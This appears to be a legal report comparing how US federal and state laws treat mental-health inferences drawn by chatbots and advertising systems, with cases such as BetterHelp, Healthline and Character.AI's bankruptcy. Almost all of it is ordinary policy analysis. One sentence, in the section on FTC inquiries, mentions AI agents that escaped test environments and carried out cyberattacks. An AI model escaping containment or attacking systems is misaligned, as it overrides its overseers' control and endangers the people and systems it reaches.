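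Suppose that an advertising system learns from clicks to give each user a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the user tends to accept certain offers at 3 am. Nobody has labelled the score, but it happens to be higher among people with depression. Under the Meta judgment, the test is whether the score allows someone to deduce information about health, even if the operator never meant to measure depression. A weak correlation may not be enough.

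If the operator has compared the score with PHQ-9 results and found a strong relationship, Article 9 should apply. Without such a comparison, whether it applies depends on the threshold that the Court hasn't set, so operators have a reason not to make one. Regulators can partly counter this incentive, because the GDPR requires companies to assess the risks of high-risk profiling in advance and lets authorities demand information and carry out audits. An authority could ask an operator to test the score on volunteers who had filled in the PHQ-9.

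The score is personal data even if it isn't health data. The operator needs a lawful basis for it, and users can ask for a copy. They can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the operator must then stop, even if no one can prove that the score measures depression.

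## United States law on inferred health data

The United States has no federal law like the GDPR that protects health data regardless of who holds it. HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, applies only to certain kinds of organisation, and a company that infers depression from ordinary chats usually isn't one of them. Such a company faces more legal risk from state laws and from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that can act against businesses that mislead or harm people. Washington State's health data law expressly covers information that an algorithm has inferred.

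### Why HIPAA rarely covers a chatbot

HIPAA's rules apply to "covered entities" and their "business associates", as HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates* explains. (HHS is the federal health department.) Covered entities are health insurers, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process their billing data. Business associates are contractors that handle patients' information for them. HHS has no authority to apply the privacy rule to other private businesses, according to Accountable's *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards?*

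Whether HIPAA protects the words "I take antidepressants" therefore depends on who receives them:

| Who receives the words | Does HIPAA apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A psychiatrist who bills insurers electronically | Yes |
| A hospital's chatbot, run by an AI company under contract to the hospital | Yes, to both the hospital and the AI company |
| A general-purpose chatbot that the person uses on their own account | No |
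| The same chatbot, in medical records that the person uploads | No, though HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy |
| A therapist who handles claims only on paper and by telephone | No |

Missouri State University's *HIPAA Privacy Rule directly regulates only 'Covered Entities'* points out that HIPAA covers a provider only if the provider conducts certain standard transactions electronically. Even a licensed therapist can therefore fall outside the law.

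HIPAA also protects conclusions that hospitals and insurers draw about patients, but it doesn't generally stop them from drawing those conclusions. They can use patients' information for treatment, payment and their own operations, including quality improvement, without asking permission each time. The health plan calls that Karlin and colleagues used to estimate depression came from this kind of setting.

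### Broken promises and unfair practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh the injury.

Deception is usually easier to prove, because the FTC can compare what a company promised with what it did. With a chatbot, the promise can appear in the product's own replies. When consumer groups tested the companion app Character.AI, a character posing as a therapist told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this from a court filing by state attorneys general. The company could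 argue that its users know the characters are fictional, but that defence is weak if the users are children.

The FTC's three best-known cases on mental health and prescription data all involved sharing information with advertising companies. All three companies settled.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoodRx, a drug discount and telehealth service (2023) | It told Facebook, Google and others about users' medicines and conditions after promising not to, and didn't notify the users | $1.5 million penalty |
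| BetterHelp, an online therapy service (2023) | It gave Facebook, Snapchat and others customers' email addresses and answers to a health questionnaire after promising to keep them private | $7.8 million for refunds |
| Cerebral, an online mental health clinic (2024) | It sent nearly 3.2 million people's data to companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok, and mailed patients postcards that appeared to reveal their treatment | $5.1 million for refunds and $2 million of a $10 million penalty |

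In the BetterHelp case, the FTC argued that revealing someone's interest in therapy was likely to cause stigma, embarrassment and distress, and could affect their chances of getting work, housing or insurance. It didn't have to show that anyone had lost a job or been refused insurance. The same argument would apply just as well to a leaked depression score.

None of the three cases depended on software guessing someone's condition. BetterHelp's came closest, because the FTC treated an email address alone as health information when it came from a list of people seeking therapy. Anyone could make that inference, and it would almost always be right. A flag from a model as unreliable as Sehgal and colleagues' would be a much harder case.

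In 2024 the FTC accused Gravy Analytics, a data broker, of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics that it had inferred from the movements of people's phones, including their medical decisions. Gravy also settled, so no court tested the argument. Gravy sold its inferences to other businesses, whereas a chatbot company could use an inference to place adverts on its own service without selling it. To call that unfair, the FTC would have to show that the adverts caused substantial injury.

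### The Health Breach Notification Rule

The FTC also enforces a rule for health records that HIPAA doesn't cover. Companies that offer such records must notify the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media after a breach. Under 2024 amendments, a breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosure, such as one to an advertising platform, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024).

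Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) explains that the amended rule also covers "emergent health data", which includes health information inferred from other kinds of information, and lists a maximum penalty of $51,744 per violation. A company subject to the rule could therefore have to notify its users if it inferred depression from their shopping habits and passed the result to an advertiser without permission.

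The Health Breach Notification Rule covers a "personal health record", which must have the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources, according to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*. ChatGPT probably has this capacity, since it can use connected apps as well as chats. But the rule is aimed at services that provide health care services or supplies, a category that includes health apps, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule*. A mental-health chatbot such as Ash, or a feature that imports medical records, is a likely candidate for coverage, but a chatbot that people mostly use for emails and recipes is a doubtful one.

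Even where the rule applies, it restricts disclosure, not inference. An operator that estimates users' moods and uses the estimates only to choose adverts on its own service does not have to report this, because it has not disclosed the estimates.

The FTC may also be reluctant to test the rule's limits. It adopted the amendments by three votes to two, and its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, joined the dissent, according to Data Counsel's *FTC Vastly Expands Reach of the Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024).

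### The inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the maker of Character.AI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) reports that the questions include how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The answers could reveal whether any of the companies infers users' mental health, which outsiders currently can't check.

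The inquiry is a study, however, and the FTC doesn't use the answers for law enforcement. According to DLA Piper (2025), such studies usually end in a staff report but can influence later cases. The report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to Miller and Swift (2026) in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. Ferguson said the report would inform the agency's enforcement strategy but signalled a cautious approach.

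On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over broader risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) connects the investigation with worries about AI safety, including incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The article does not suggest that the FTC is looking at health inferences.

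At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Ferguson called Section 5 "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy and urged Congress to keep working on a national privacy law, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. At the time, only two of the agency's five seats were filled.

### Washington's consent rule

Washington State's *My Health My Data Act* (2023) protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health status. This expressly includes information that a company derives from non-health data, "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning", to link someone with a health condition. The Act also defines "collect" to include "infer", so a company needs permission even to make such an inference.

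An operator can infer that a user is depressed only if the user has consented to this for a specified purpose or if the inference is necessary for a service that the user requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Sharing the inference requires separate consent. Selling it requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year, and the operator can't make signing a condition of service. Users can also have the data deleted, including copies passed to others.

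The operator of a mental-health chatbot could plausibly argue that users had asked the chatbot to estimate their symptoms and adapt its support to them, but the operator of a general-purpose chatbot that estimated symptoms to choose adverts could not.

In 2012, the media reported that a retailer had assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), guidance from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, treats such a score as protected data, even though the purchases themselves are not. The Act does not cover data that a company never processes to identify anyone's health status.

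Recipe requests therefore become health data in Washington State when somebody searches them for signs of depression. This avoids the main difficulty with the European approach, under which an ordinary chat history might need special protection before anyone has analysed it. The invented message to the sister could still count as health data before any analysis, because the Act lists "symptoms" and the writer describes several.

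The same wording leaves a gap for a score like the earlier one, which predicts who accepts offers at 3 am and happens to correlate with depression. The clause on inferences applies to information that a company processes *to* link a person with a health condition. An operator that never checks what its score measures can say it had no such purpose. This defence would probably work better under Washington's law than before the European Court of Justice, which ignores the company's aim.

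The Act also doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it wouldn't stop an employer from scoring staff messages for signs of burnout.

Character.AI sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and put its user data up for sale, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts and the risk scores it had assigned to flagged users. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests. Washington's Act doesn't treat a bankruptcy transfer as a sale if the buyer complies with the Act, so such a transfer requires no signatures. Users elsewhere may have much weaker rights over risk scores they never knew existed.

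### California and Maryland

California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, such as their preferences, "psychological trends", predispositions or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data are entitled to these inferences, even if the business generated them internally. A Californian could therefore ask a chatbot company whether it has a neuroticism score for them, a right that most laws don't provide.

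The Act is weaker on how businesses use this information. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, including health information, but the business doesn't need their consent beforehand. Someone who doesn't know that a business has given them a depression score is unlikely to object to it.

California has nevertheless brought the enforcement case that comes closest to covering illness inferred from ordinary reading. In July 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of sharing data that included the titles of articles people had read. A title addressed to people newly diagnosed with a disease suggests that the reader has it, and the settlement bars Healthline from sharing such titles with advertisers. The state did not require the inference to be certain, since a curious reader or a worried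 relative could open the same article.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, is stricter than either. It defines consumer health data as personal data that a company "uses to identify" someone's physical or mental health status, which would include an inference. Companies may collect or process such data only where strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested, and they may not sell it even if the person agrees. An operator in Maryland therefore can't use a consent button to justify advertising to people it has identified as depressed.

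### Lawsuits

Washington is unusual in letting individuals sue over health data. Connecticut and Nevada have passed similar laws without this right, according to WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025). The lawsuit, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, alleges that Amazon code inside other companies' apps collected people's locations without their knowledge. The plaintiff argues that locations give insight into health.

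To win, a plaintiff must meet the requirements of Washington's Consumer Protection Act, including an injury to business or property. Distress alone isn't enough, which is a serious obstacle for someone complaining that a company secretly labelled them depressed. Maxwell argues that her data has tangible value and that Amazon took it. The same federal court accepted a similar argument in a 2024 case against Costco, as Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes. No court appears to have decided how strong an inference must be for the My Health My Data Act to apply.

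Most other litigation relies on wiretapping laws and concerns websites that send visitors' activity to advertising companies, with mixed results in 2026:

- In June, a federal judge in California let parts of a case proceed against an online pharmacy accused of letting Meta intercept health information (Mealey's' *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy’s Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026)).
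- In October, Washington's Supreme Court held that the state's older privacy act didn't prohibit a children's hospital from using Meta's tracking tool on its public website (Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*).
- Later that month, a federal appeals court revived a case against a seller of prescription glasses (Duane Morris).

These cases are about who received a communication, not what anyone concluded from it. Wiretapping laws do not apply well to a chatbot operator that analyses its own users' messages, because the operator is generally a party to the conversation.

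### Laws written for chatbots

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, HB 452, regulates advertising more directly. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. With a few exceptions, suppliers can't sell or share users' health information or anything users type. They also can't use what someone types to decide whether to show an advert, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advert is for the chatbot itself.

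This ban applies whether or not a message or score counts as health data. It covers "I take antidepressants", a guess based on pronoun use and a remark about having cereal for dinner equally. But it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot unless the company promotes it for mental health or people could reasonably believe it is meant for that, which would leave many people's most personal conversations without its protection.

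A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically or "detect emotions or mental states". A therapist in Illinois therefore can't use software that estimates a client's depression from their voice. Because the law regulates therapy rather than privacy, an advertiser could buy the same estimate without breaking this law.

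California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. The law doesn't limit what operators infer, and it arguably pushes them to infer more, since they can't refer someone to a crisis line without detecting the risk. People injured by a violation can sue, so litigation doesn't have to wait for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). New York and Connecticut also have laws on companion chatbots.

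Many more state laws may follow. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026 and argues that a patchwork of rules would make compliance harder without protecting children well. The complaint about compliance is fair, since a company serving the whole country already has to get consent in Washington, offer an opt-out in California and accept that it cannot rely on consent in Maryland. It could avoid much of this difficulty by not inferring users' mental health for advertising in any state.

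Attempts to override state laws have had little success. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. In June 2026, Miller and Swift described efforts to block state legislation as faltering. Federal bills on chatbots have focused on children. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors but wouldn't set general rules on inferred health data.

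### Regulating data or regulating its use

Washington and Maryland regulate particular types of data, while Utah's advertising ban restricts a particular use. Daniel Solove contrasts these two approaches in *Data Is What Data Does* and prefers rules on use, because almost any data can reveal something sensitive.

Paul Ohm, another American legal scholar, defended such lists in *Sensitive Information* (2015), provided that lawmakers choose what to list by studying how people could misuse each type of information. With a list, a company knows its duties in advance and a regulator doesn't have to wait for evidence of harm.

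Solove could reply that regulating use doesn't mean waiting for harm, because a law can ban a risky use in advance, as Utah's does. This answer works well for mental-health chatbots, where nearly every conversation is sensitive, but less well for general-purpose ones. If Utah's ban applied to every chatbot, it would also stop a company from advertising boots to a hiker. To avoid that, lawmakers would have to define which conversations are too sensitive for advertising, and so would again be sorting data by type.

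The two approaches are closer than they may seem, because Washington's and Maryland's definitions both depend partly on what a company does with data and so already regulate use to some extent. The most convincing combination would be Maryland's limit on making and using health inferences, which people can't waive, and a ban like Utah's for services that invite people to discuss their mental health. Neither would reliably cover the unlabelled 3 am score unless a regulator could make the company test what the score measures.

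| Law | Who must comply | Do inferences count? | Who can sue or enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA | Insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors | Yes, if one of these holds them | HHS and state attorneys general |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | Only if the practice is unfair or deceptive | FTC |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Providers of health records outside HIPAA | Yes | FTC |
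| Washington My Health My Data Act | Companies that handle health data and do business in the state | Yes, by name | Attorney general and individuals |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger businesses | Yes, by name | State authorities; individuals only for some data breaches |
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Companies that handle enough residents' data | Yes, if used to identify health status | Attorney general |
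| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots | The advertising ban covers anything based on what users type | State consumer protection division |
| Illinois AI therapy law | Anyone offering therapy | Therapists can't let AI detect mental states | State licensing department |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No rule on inferences | Individuals whom a violation injures |
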